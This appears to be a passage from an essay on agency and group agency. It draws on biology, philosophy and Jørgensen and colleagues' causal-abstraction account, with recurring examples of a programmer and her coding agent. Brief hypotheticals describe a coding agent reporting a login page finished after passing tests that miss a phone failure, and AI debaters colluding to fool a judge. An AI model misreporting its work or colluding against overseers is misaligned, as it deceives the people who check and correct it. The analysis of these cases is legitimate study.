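- A *rain sign* shows whether it was raining a minute ago. The weather, wet or dry, has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one minute to the next.
- A *push-button lamp* changes state if someone presses its button and otherwise stays as it is. There is a 50 per cent chance of a press each minute.

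Without any information, the next state of the loose switch is uncertain by one bit. Knowing its present state leaves some uncertainty, because it might flip, so

$$A^*=1-\left(0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}\right)\approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The other values follow in the same way:

| Device | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose switch | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Rain sign | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
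| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rain sign's present state predicts its next state as well as the switch's does, but only because the weather is persistent. Its score for $A$ is zero because anyone who can see the weather learns nothing more from the sign. Neither the lamp's present state nor the button alone helps predict the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues use this logical pattern, called "exclusive or", as their standard example of a system and an environment that must be considered together.

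To find a boundary, they start with a small system, add one variable at a time, and keep those that improve the prediction. Adding the button to the lamp raises $A^*$ from 0 to 1 bit, which suggests that the lamp alone was too small a unit. But the method can keep adding variables that don't belong. Two loose switches in different cities have a combined $A^*$ of 1.06 bits, twice the score of one, although neither affects the other. The journal version of the paper, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), acknowledges that $A^*$ and $A$ never fall as a system grows. A precise boundary therefore requires an extra penalty for size, which somebody has to choose.

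The search is also large. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are $2^n-2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a million for 20 variables. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to simulated ecosystems with a stricter rule. It counts a group of species as an individual only if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts do, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

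These measures also need something to vary. A rock that never changes scores zero, as it should, because there was no uncertainty about its future to reduce. But an animal that kept its temperature perfectly constant would also score zero on a record of its temperature, despite the work of keeping it constant. The visitors would have to measure what the animal does to stay warm. They would also have to choose how often to measure, since some patterns show up over seconds and others over years. The observer still has to make choices, but the calculation makes them explicit, so another observer can repeat them or try different ones.

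### The size of a goal

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, proposed in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) that the boundary of a self depends on the largest goals it can pursue. He measures a goal by how far it extends in space and time, and calls the region covered by a system's largest goals its *cognitive light cone*. A bacterium tries to change the sugar concentration immediately around it over the next few moments. A dog can care about its territory and about dinner this evening, but not about what happens in the next town in a month. A person can work towards something that will happen on the other side of the world after her death.

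In Levin's account, an agent's boundary can grow and shrink. Cells in an animal's body exchange electrical and chemical signals through channels between them, and together they build and repair organs that no single cell could plan. Levin describes cancer as cells dropping out of this network, so that their goals shrink to the size of a single cell and they treat the rest of the body as an environment to exploit. In an experiment published in 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin put cancer-causing genes into frog embryos and then altered the voltage across the cells' membranes. Fewer tadpoles developed tumour-like growths, even though the cells were still making the harmful proteins. This is good evidence that electrical signals help to control tumours, but weaker evidence that the cells' goals changed size, because a biologist could also explain the result as a change in the signals that regulate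 cell division.

Levin's measure also requires us to decide which goals a system has. A young squirrel that has never seen a winter will bury nuts in autumn. Its light cone extends for months if its goal is to have food in February, but only for about a minute if its goal is to get this nut into the ground. Levin accepts that the goals we attribute to a system depend on the observer, and thinks experiments should decide between these attributions by showing which one gives the most control over the system. For instance, one could dig up the squirrel's nuts in front of it and see whether it collects more.

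### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's mind can include objects outside her body. In the paper's example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Their principle is that a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens elsewhere.

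They support this with research on the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Skilled players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, so they do some of their thinking by pressing the button.

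A useful object isn't always part of its user's mind. Owning a library card, for example, doesn't give someone millions of beliefs. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down its contents because he had accepted them. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a close causal connection between a mind and an object doesn't make the object part of the mind. They are right about that, but Clark and Chalmers rely on the notebook's role in explaining what Otto does. The harder question is whether "he wants to see the exhibition and knows that the address is in his notebook" explains his trip just as well. This explanation predicts the same walk to 53rd Street, and it also predicts what he will do if he loses the notebook.

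Abel and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers to support the claim that an agent has many possible boundaries. But Clark and Chalmers think that people who draw the boundary at the skull are making a mistake, so they don't leave the choice to the observer.

### Around the hive

An observer can draw a boundary around each honeybee, around the colony, or around the colony and its comb. Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to contain other individuals, and they discuss ants, which raise the same problem. Most worker ants don't reproduce and the members of a colony aren't physically joined, yet the colony persists and adapts. Krakauer and colleagues have changed their minds about how to measure a colony's individuality. In 2014 they expected a colony to score highly on $A^*-A$, but in 2020 they gave the name "colonial individuality" to $A$. The push-button lamp has the highest $A$ of the three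 devices and the lowest $A^*-A$, so the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders.

A Markov blanket for the colony might consist of its foragers, since the other bees get most of their information about flowers from them. But a worker usually spends her first three weeks inside the hive before she starts foraging, so a blanket defined as a fixed set of bees will soon leave out some of the current foragers. If the blanket is instead a role that different bees fill, a modeller has to decide when a bee is performing it.

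Levin's measure gives the clearest reason to treat the colony as a unit. A worker that hatches in June usually dies before autumn, but the honey she helps store feeds bees that hatch months later. The colony's food stores therefore outlast any summer worker. As with the squirrel, storing food counts as a large goal only if the colony would change its behaviour when its stores are at risk, and to some extent it does. Beekeepers know that bees with plenty of empty comb collect nectar more eagerly. The comb therefore helps control foraging as well as holding honey, so by Clark and Chalmers's principle it is arguably part of the system that decides how much to collect.

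### Between the programmer and her software

The programmer and her coding agent communicate through messages on a screen and through the files they both edit. Like the whiteboard, these messages and files don't form a blanket in the sense of the formula, because they don't contain everything the two have in common. She remembers discussions that are no longer on the screen, and the software may have kept notes on them. The two have also learned from many of the same manuals, so someone who knew which shortcuts the software tends to use could guess some of hers without reading their messages.

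Under Krakauer and colleagues' approach, the answer depends on the time step. If the user reviews each change the software makes as it comes in, an observer has to know the state of both to predict what the program will look like in ten minutes. If she leaves the software running overnight, her state adds nothing to a ten-minute prediction made at three in the morning, but it adds a great deal to a one-month prediction because she decides what to build next. Levin's measure also separates the two by timescale. The software's task may end when the login page works, whereas she may want her company to survive for another ten years.

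The coding agent fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions less well than Otto's notebook does. It may always be within reach, but the programmer doesn't trust it automatically, since she rejected its first attempt. It would come closer to being part of her mind if she stopped checking its work and accepted every change. But she would then understand less of the program, and the case for calling its contents her beliefs would rest on text she had never read or endorsed, whereas Otto wrote his own notes. The coding agent also chooses most of its own steps, while the notebook never chooses Otto's route to the museum. An observer who counts the agent as part of the programmer will therefore be slow to notice when it starts working towards something she doesn't want.

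## When do several agents count as one?

Suppose two ice-cream kiosks stand at opposite ends of a beach, and a pricing program at each kiosk chooses a high or a low price every morning. Each kiosk makes a profit of £300 if both charge the high price and £100 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it takes nearly all the customers and makes £500, while the other makes nothing.

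One woman owns both kiosks, so she scores each program on the combined profit, which is 6 when both prices are high, 5 when only one is, and 2 when both are low. Each program scores higher by charging the high price, whatever the other does, so both charge it every day. Game theorists call this a game of identical interests, because every outcome gives the two players the same score. An observer could describe the programs as two agents, or as one agent that sets both prices to maximise the combined profit. Both descriptions predict the same prices, so the observer could watch the kiosks all summer without learning which is better.

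Then the woman sells one of the kiosks, and each owner scores her program on the profit of her own kiosk. Each program now does better by charging the low price, because its kiosk makes 5 instead of 3 if the other's price is high, and 1 instead of 0 if the other's price is low. The programs are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by "defecting" (here, charging the low price), but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Both prices fall, and the combined profit drops to 2. A single agent maximising the combined profit would have kept both prices high and made 6, so mutual defection refutes the hypothesis that the programs are such an agent. It also rules out a single agent that cares more about one kiosk than the other, because both kiosks would make more if both prices were high.

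The observer can rule out that the programs are one agent that wants people to have cheap ice cream, because such an agent would have charged the low price before the sale as well. She can do this only because she has seen the programs under both sets of payoffs.

High prices after the sale would have been harder to interpret, because the programs might not have detected the change, or each might have expected that a price cut today would make the other cut its price tomorrow. To rule out the second explanation, the observer could tell both programs that the beach will close for good tomorrow. Two self-interested programs would then cut their prices, but a single agent maximising the combined profit wouldn't.

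### Sharing an intention

Philosophers who study cooperation usually start from what the participants intend. Michael Bratman argues that two friends who walk to the station together differ from two strangers who happen to walk there side by side because the friends share an intention. He defines this shared intention in terms of their individual intentions. Each friend intends that they walk there together, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. All this is common knowledge between them, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

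In one of Bratman's examples, two gangsters each intend that they go to New York together, but each plans to do it by forcing the other into the boot of a car. They don't share an intention, because neither wants the trip to come about through the other's intention. Two people who both intend to paint a house together also don't share an intention if one insists on red all over and the other on blue, because their plans conflict. They may still have different reasons for painting it, such as one wanting the money and the other a nicer street.

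In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that people's capacity to plan their own activities over time, with a few further elements, is enough for them to act together. His account doesn't posit a group mind, as Fourie (2026) points out in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, so the friends on their way to the station are still two agents.

Margaret Gilbert's rival account, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, treats the friends as closer to one agent. She holds that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". Neither friend can then cancel the plan alone, and each owes it to the other to do her part. If one turns back halfway through the walk without a word, the other is entitled to complain, and Gilbert thinks personal intentions alone can't explain why. Bratman can reply that friends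 who plan a walk usually also promise to come, or knowingly let each other rely on their coming, and that this explains why the complaint is justified.

People also cause things together without sharing an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses polluters whose separate projects add up to severe environmental damage. None of them intends the damage, and they seem too loosely connected to intend it as a group. The low prices on the beach arose similarly.

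A group can even outperform all its members without being an agent. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on large societies of AI agents, uses the term "collective intelligence" for a group's ability to achieve a better result than its best member could alone. Suppose three friends guess that a pumpkin weighs 8, 9 and 13 kilos, then agree on the average, 10, which is correct. The group has done better than any of its members, but the friends may still bid against one another when the pumpkin is sold.

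### Three partners and a net

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of group agency that applies to companies, courts and states. According to Fourie, List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. List thinks that well-organised groups really are agents, because social scientists couldn't otherwise make sense of what these groups do.

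To have views of its own, a group must form them from its members' views, which is harder than it looks. Suppose three partners run a vineyard. They agree that nets are worth buying if and only if the starlings will return next year and nets will keep them off. They then vote on each proposition separately.

| | The starlings will return | Nets will keep them off | Nets are worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
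| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. Someone predicting the partnership's behaviour from its votes would expect it to buy nets based on two of the votes, but not to buy them based on the third.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views on linked propositions like these if it accepts any consistent combination of members' views, treats all members alike, and settles every proposition in the same way from the members' views on that proposition alone.

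Combining preferences causes a similar problem. Suppose Ana ranks nets above noise and noise above doing nothing, Ben ranks noise above nothing and nothing above nets, and Cara ranks nothing above nets and nets above noise. Majorities then prefer nets to noise, noise to nothing, and nothing to nets. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number it gives nets would have to be higher than itself. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about combining preferences. A later paper by List and Pettit, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, explains that they needed their own theorem because Arrow's doesn't straightforwardly cover linked judgments.

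The partners can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. They could let Ana decide everything, which wouldn't treat them alike. Or they could vote only on the starlings and on whether nets work, and use the results to decide whether to buy nets. The partnership would then buy nets, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

Some groups don't face the dilemma. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proved that majority voting is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views are the same as hers. If Cara also doubted that nets work, the partners could line up as Ana, Ben, Cara, and the partnership would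 share Ben's views.

List and Pettit conclude that a group that stays consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and they take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected to claims of this kind because, in his view, every action of a company starts with its members, and a group has only "as if" intentions, described by analogy with people, who have minds. He is right that the partners' votes and their chosen rule fully explain why the partnership bought nets. But a salesman who polled the partners on whether nets are worth buying would wrongly predict that the partnership wouldn't buy them. To predict correctly, he has to ask how the partnership forms its views. If good predictions are what matter, that is enough to justify treating the partnership as an agent.

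In 2021, List extended his account to AI. He holds that agency can run on biological, social or electronic "hardware", so an AI system can be an agent for the same reason a company can. When either causes harm, it may be hard to hold any individual responsible. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, List's solution is that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or somebody has agreed to take over the liability. The reply objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

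The theorem about judgments doesn't depend on what the members are made of. If an AI system took over Cara's vote, the partnership could face the same dilemma and resolve it in the same way. List's definition therefore allows people and AI systems to form one group agent. It is less clear whether anyone could blame such a group. David Storrs-Fox discussed that question in the opening talk at the University of Oxford's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

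### Can a person and an AI system share an intention?

*Acting with AI* (2026), which is about legal liability for harm that AI agents cause, argues that people and the AI agents they use don't act together in Bratman's sense. Bratman's conditions include an intention to do something together, responsiveness to each other, a commitment to carry on, and common knowledge of all this. The paper holds that current AI systems don't form such intentions, have no commitments and can't take part in common knowledge. They only create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and the paper uses the places where the illusion breaks down to work out who should be responsible for harm.

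Roboticists have tended to assume the opposite. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) draws on psychology and philosophy to list what a robot needs to work with people, including a shared goal and the intention to achieve it, common ground with its partner, and the ability to negotiate a plan. The requirement that the partners agree on parts of the plan that fit together comes from Bratman. Such a list makes sense for a robot only if a state that functions as an intention is sufficient.

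Bratman's own theory gives the roboticists some support, because it describes an intention mainly by what it does. An intention settles what to do, guides further planning, and rules out options that conflict with it. A coding agent that writes out a plan, keeps to it and revises it when the user objects has something that does at least some of this. One could test how well the agent's plans mesh with the user's by having her edit the same file by hand while it works. The agent is adjusting its plan to hers if it notices and moves to another part of the work, but is only following its own plan if it overwrites her changes.

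Common knowledge is harder to achieve. The programmer can read the software's plan, and the software can read her messages. But in a long session the software may lose access to what she wrote in the morning, and she may still assume they both know it. The case for a shared intention is weaker still on Gilbert's account. If the programmer closes her laptop halfway through the task, she doesn't seem to have broken an obligation to the software. So the two can share an intention in Bratman's sense if it is enough for their plans to function in the right way, but probably not in Gilbert's.

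*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) considers the whole system without asking about shared intentions. It says a system has "functional agency" if it can choose actions that further an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper applies this definition to language-model agents together with the person who sets the task, answers questions and approves actions, and argues that the whole can be more capable than its parts. The definition requires a system to choose its means but not its ends, so the system can qualify even if the person supplies the goal.

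This does not settle when describing the whole is better than describing its members. The programmer meets all three conditions by herself, and would do so even if the software did nothing useful.

### When a simpler model gives the right answers

Jørgensen and colleagues propose starting with a detailed causal model in which every member of a group makes its own decisions, then looking for a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces several members. The group counts as one agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens after interventions and its decision-maker responds to them as an agent with a goal would.

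Let $V$ stand for the variables in the detailed model and $V^*$ for those in the simpler one. Two translations connect the models. One, $\tau$, turns a detailed description of what happened into a simple one. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention $y$ on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate,

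$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\mid \omega(y)\big)$$

An observer gets the same answer whether she works out all the details and then simplifies, or simplifies first and then works out the rest.

In the beach example, the detailed model has two programs that each choose a price, and the simple model has a single agent that chooses both prices to maximise the combined profit. Suppose a nearby shop starts selling cheap ice cream, so that cutting either price would now raise the combined profit. While one woman owns both kiosks, both models predict that both prices will fall. Once she sells one of the kiosks, the models' predictions differ, and the simple model's is wrong. Whether the programs count as one agent therefore depends on which interventions the observer wants the model to cover. They can count as one for an observer who will never need to predict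 the effects of a sale.

A group can fail even if its members have identical interests. In an example like one from Jørgensen and colleagues, two coworkers get a joint bonus of 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats don't match. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay with it indefinitely. A single agent choosing for both of them would always pick the new one. The pricing programs didn't have this problem because, under one owner, the high price was better for each of them whatever the other did.

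The colleagues would also avoid it if each assumed that the other would make the best response to her choice. Both would then choose the new format, and the simpler model would be correct. So two groups with the same goals and options can differ in whether they make up one agent, because their members reason in different ways. Jørgensen et al. leave most of these ways of reasoning to later work.

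### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts. A *critic* learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself, because the critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor only to get a high prediction. Yet engineers build such systems to get reward, and the systems are often good at it.

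Suppose a video service uses such a system to choose between an alarming video and a calm one. The alarming video makes the user anxious with probability 0.7 and the calm one does so with probability 0.2. An anxious user keeps watching with probability 0.8 and a relaxed user with probability 0.3. The reward is 1 if she keeps watching and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic's predictions are

$$\begin{aligned}
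\text{alarming:}&\quad 0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.3=0.65\\
\text{calm:}&\quad 0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.3=0.40
\end{aligned}$$

The actor therefore plays the alarming video. Now suppose users change, so that anxious people keep watching with probability 0.3 and relaxed people with probability 0.8. The critic's predictions become 0.45 for the alarming video and 0.70 for the calm one, and the actor switches to the calm one. A model with a single reward-maximising agent and no critic also predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all values of the probabilities, as long as the critic predicts perfectly and the actor always takes the best-rated action.

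Kenton and colleagues had suggested modeling the two parts as a single agent, but they didn't show why this was legitimate. The proof does, and it also resolves a puzzle about incentives. If one applies a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram to the actor and the critic separately, neither appears to have an incentive to change the user's mood. The combined agent does have this incentive, because her mood affects whether she keeps watching. An engineer who checked only the aims of the parts would miss it.

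The single-agent model doesn't cover every intervention, though. If somebody tampered with the critic so that it always rated calm videos higher, the actor would play them even when they brought in less reward. The single-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent the tampering. It can also be inaccurate early in training, while the critic's predictions are still poor.

### Ruling out a collective agent

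Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can show that a group isn't an agent. It applies when every member follows a fixed policy, which doesn't change when other mechanisms in the model change. In that case, no simpler model of the kind they consider can represent the group as a non-trivial agent if it distinguishes all the situations that the group's decision depends on. For example, grouping a thousand ordinary thermostats together doesn't make them an agent.

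The requirement to keep situations apart prevents an observer from mistaking a change in conditions for a change in policy. Suppose a heating network always runs at full power when it is below zero outside and at half power when it is between 0 and 10 degrees. An observer who records both kinds of day as "cold" would see mostly half power in a mild winter and mostly full power in a harsh one, so the network's policy would seem to have changed even though it had not.

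Such a result could be useful in AI safety. In a proposal called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers so that a human judge can spot the mistakes in each. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like theirs to show that the debaters don't form a collective agent. But two language models with fixed networks can still adapt to what they read in a debate, so the result is reassuring only if there are good grounds for treating their policies as fixed. It also doesn't apply to systems that do change their policies, which are the most likely to form a collective agent by accident.

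### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Few real groups will match a simpler model exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation to measure how close groups come, with five countries, a total of 1,000 citizens, and three ways to vote on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes at level $q$ and the world total is $Q$, then citizen $i$ of that country has the utility

$$U_i=a_iq-b_iq^2-d_iQ^2$$

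Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution up to a point, but the world's total pollution harms her. The interventions reduced $a_i$, the strength of citizen $i$'s wish for pollution, by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

The detailed model computed how all the citizens would act in response to one another. The simpler one treated each country as an agent whose utility function had the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences should change their country's utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention (or their average, where chance was involved).

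| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* voting, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes it worth their while to tell the truth. The country then chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities:

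$$\sum_i U_i=\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)q-\Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)q^2-\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)Q^2$$

This sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country is a single agent by construction. The fall of 95.0 per cent therefore measures how well the neural network learned a translation that was guaranteed to exist. Jørgensen and colleagues call this voting method unrealistic and use it as a simple first case.

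*Median voting* is a better test. Each country adopts the middle value of the levels its citizens vote for, and these choices are not mathematically guaranteed to fit a single utility function of the assumed form. The median voter can also change from one intervention to the next. The error still fell by 88.6 per cent, so treating the country as an agent was a good approximation.

Under a *random dictator*, a citizen picked by chance decides for the country. Treating the country as an agent in this case made the predictions 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. The country still has a goal on any given day, because it does exactly what the current dictator wants, and her utility function predicts its actions perfectly. But the next draw may pick someone with different preferences, so the country has no stable goal that an observer could learn.

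The simulated citizens always chose the best response to everyone else, and their preferences fell within narrow ranges and followed one formula. Each intervention tended to move a country's citizens in the same direction, so the simulation doesn't show whether median voting would do as well after a campaign that split a country in half. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that interventions wouldn't change how a country weighed world pollution against its own. They studied only the outcomes in which no citizen could gain by changing her vote, which leaves out how groups learn, argue or break up. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept. It contains no AI systems, though they suggest applying the method to groups of language-model agents.

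### The colony and the programmer

A honeybee colony does well by this standard when it forages. Researchers made the right kind of intervention when they swapped a rich feeder and a poor one, and a model of the colony as one agent seeking as much sugar as possible predicts the result from the strength of the syrup in the two feeders alone. The result about fixed policies doesn't settle the matter, because a forager that abandons a weakened feeder could be changing her policy or following a fixed rule about weak syrup.

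The colony is one agent when it forages and in most choices of a new home, but not when its workers reproduce. A few workers lay eggs while the queen is alive, and other workers eat most of those eggs. To predict this, a biologist needs a model in which bees have conflicting goals, and evolutionary theory explains the conflict. Jørgensen and colleagues' account supports treating the colony as one agent in the first two cases, because its only test is whether the simpler model predicts well. Bratman's account doesn't, since nobody has shown that bees have intentions about what they will do together.

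Whether the *person with the coding agent* counts as one agent depends on what changes. If we model the pair as one agent that wants a good login page, we can predict how they adapt when most customers start to log in by phone. But this is weak evidence that the two form one agent, because the person's goal alone explains the adaptation. Similarly, a country with the same dictator every day has a predictable policy because the dictator sets it.

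A better test of whether they count as one agent would use a case where their goals lead to different outcomes, as the sale on the beach did. Suppose none of the programmer's tests checks whether the login page works on a phone, and the software passes them all and reports that it has finished. If she tries the page on her phone, finds that it doesn't work and sends the software back to fix it, the pair still ends up with the page she wanted. If she has gone home, the page passes the tests but still doesn't work on a phone. To predict both outcomes, an observer needs to know what each of them is aiming at and who is checking the work, so a model with two agents predicts better than a model with one.

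The programmer and her software would be closer to a collective agent with its own goal if changing either one changed what both worked towards. This already happens to a small extent when she borrows an idea from the software's second attempt and then wants it in the finished page. An experimenter could measure the effect by giving similar programmers coding agents with different design habits and comparing what the programmers say they want at the end. Unless the effect were large, it would be more accurate to call them two agents with a common plan.

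## Can humans, machines and other organisms become one agent?

A programmer and her coding agent can separate at any time and continue without each other, unlike the cells in her body. The distant ancestors of those cells lived and reproduced alone, as bacteria still do, but a skin cell that falls off her arm soon dies and leaves no descendants. Biologists call this kind of change an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of something larger, and natural selection then acts on the larger thing as a whole. A few biologists have recently argued that people and AI systems could go through such a transition together.

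The larger thing that forms in a transition is an *evolutionary individual*, meaning that it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Being an evolutionary individual is different from being an agent. A chromosome meets all three conditions, but hardly anyone would say that it acts for a goal. Mules are agents on most definitions, but they can't evolve as a lineage because they are almost always sterile. Transitions matter here because they are the clearest cases in which several agents became one and stayed that way.

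### How independent organisms became parts

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. They still carry a little DNA and divide, but they have lost most of their genes and can't reproduce outside the cell. In most animals only the mother passes them on, which limits conflict. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that if both parents did, harmful mutations could spread unchecked. For example, a mutant that copied itself faster but produced less energy could crowd out the other parent's mitochondria in every generation. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, the mutant can't enter healthy family lines, and it tends to die out with the offspring it weakens.

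An animal's body starts from a single fertilised egg, which limits conflict between its cells. The cells are almost genetically identical, so a liver cell that helps the body reproduce also helps pass on copies of its own genes. Mutations can break this arrangement. A cancer cell keeps dividing despite signals to stop, and its descendants multiply at the body's expense. They nearly always die with the body, but a few tumour lineages have survived by spreading to other animals. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer by biting one another, and dogs spread a genital cancer by mating. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) treats these tumours as evolving populations in their own right. They descend from an animal's own cells but can reproduce without that animal.

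Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which leaves nearly all the egg-laying to the queen. The colony reproduces when a swarm leaves to start a new one. Rainey compares life's levels to Russian dolls, with bees inside colonies, cells inside bees and mitochondria inside cells. Natural selection can act at each level, so what benefits a cell may harm the bee.

Bees in a colony are related, as are the cells in a body, and the main puzzle is how these groups came to reproduce as groups. Mitochondria and their hosts were unrelated and could already reproduce separately, so the puzzle is how they came to reproduce together. A person and an AI system would face the same problem as mitochondria and their hosts, with the added difficulty that the AI system may not reproduce at all.

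### Unity of purpose

Okasha holds that we may treat an organism as an agent only if its evolved traits share a purpose. A hare's long legs, large ears and brown coat all help it survive and breed, so it makes sense to ask what the hare is trying to do. If its legs had evolved to escape foxes but its coat had evolved to attract them, the question would have no good answer.

A parasite and its host can come close to becoming one agent. A cricket with a hairworm inside it may jump into a pond, where the worm breeds and the cricket often drowns. Nobody could predict the jump from the cricket's interest in staying alive. The cricket's body contains two organisms with different purposes, and the worm's purpose explains the jump.

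Conflict also occurs among an organism's own parts. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria are inherited through seeds and not pollen, so their genes lose nothing, while the genes in the nucleus lose one of their two routes into the next generation. According to *How many ways can you die*, a paper on definitions of an organism, Okasha accepts that unity of purpose sometimes breaks down, because some traits evolve by chance or benefit a gene at the organism's expense. Unity of purpose is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much the parts conflict and over what. Such a plant is a single agent when it grows towards the light, but it is a poor candidate for one when it flowers, because its genes conflict over whether to make pollen.

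Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, treats this as a question of degree. He measures how much agency a whole adds to that of its parts by how well it resolves conflicts between them, including conflicts it can resolve only by accepting a short-term loss. This measure doesn't involve reproduction, so it could apply to a team of people and machines.

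### When it pays to exploit a partner

An invented example shows how shared reproduction can align two organisms, and how easily the alignment can fail. A beetle without microbes leaves eight offspring. A helpful strain of microbe supplies a vitamin that lets its host leave ten, each of which inherits one copy of the microbe. A harmful strain takes more food from its host, which leaves only seven offspring, each with one copy, but this strain also makes spores that can infect five other beetles.

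If the beetles live so far apart that no spore reaches another host, the helpful strain leaves ten copies and the harmful strain seven. The helpful strain spreads. If the beetles live close together and all five infections succeed, the harmful strain leaves twelve copies and spreads instead. When a fraction $q$ of the infections succeed, exploiting the host pays if

$$7+5q>10,\qquad\text{that is, if } q>0.6$$

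Modelling the beetle and its microbes as one agent that aims to produce as many beetles as possible gives good predictions while $q$ stays low. Once crowding pushes $q$ above 0.6, the predictions fail, much as the single-agent model of the two ice-cream kiosks failed after the sale. They can fail without any change in the beetle or the microbes. Tumour cells in a Tasmanian devil are like the harmful strain because they can spread to new hosts through biting.

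Biologists classify relationships like these by who gains and who loses, compared with living apart. The beetle and the helpful strain both gain, so their relationship is a *mutualism*. The harmful strain gains while its host loses, so their relationship is *parasitism*. If two strains in one beetle eat the same food, each may leave fewer copies than it would alone, in which case they are in *competition*.

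Mutualism doesn't make two organisms one. A bumblebee and a clover plant both gain when the bee collects nectar and spreads pollen, but they have separate offspring, and a plant that attracted bees without making nectar would save sugar. Many orchids attract insects and give them nothing. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* argues that parts belong to one evolutionary individual only if their fitness is linked, so that they share an interest. A microbe that helps an animal's metabolism but has no more offspring as a result would not be part of the same evolutionary individual, though it might belong to the same self-maintaining body.

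### Copying from outside

Natural selection can strengthen a partnership whose members already reproduce together. It is harder to explain how such partnerships start, because selection among groups needs groups that leave offspring like themselves. Rainey's answer is *ecological scaffolding*, in which the environment makes groups reproduce before they have evolved a way to do so. He imagines bacteria that need oxygen from the surface of a pond and form mats around its reeds. When one mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift over and colonise the empty reed. The surviving mat has in effect had offspring, although its cells have no special ability to form groups.

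Rainey also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They put equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical except for a fluorescent protein, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. In one version they chose the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mix, and in the control they chose at random. The green cells grew faster. After 35 rounds they had taken over every community in the control, but mixed communities survived where the researchers selected for yellow.

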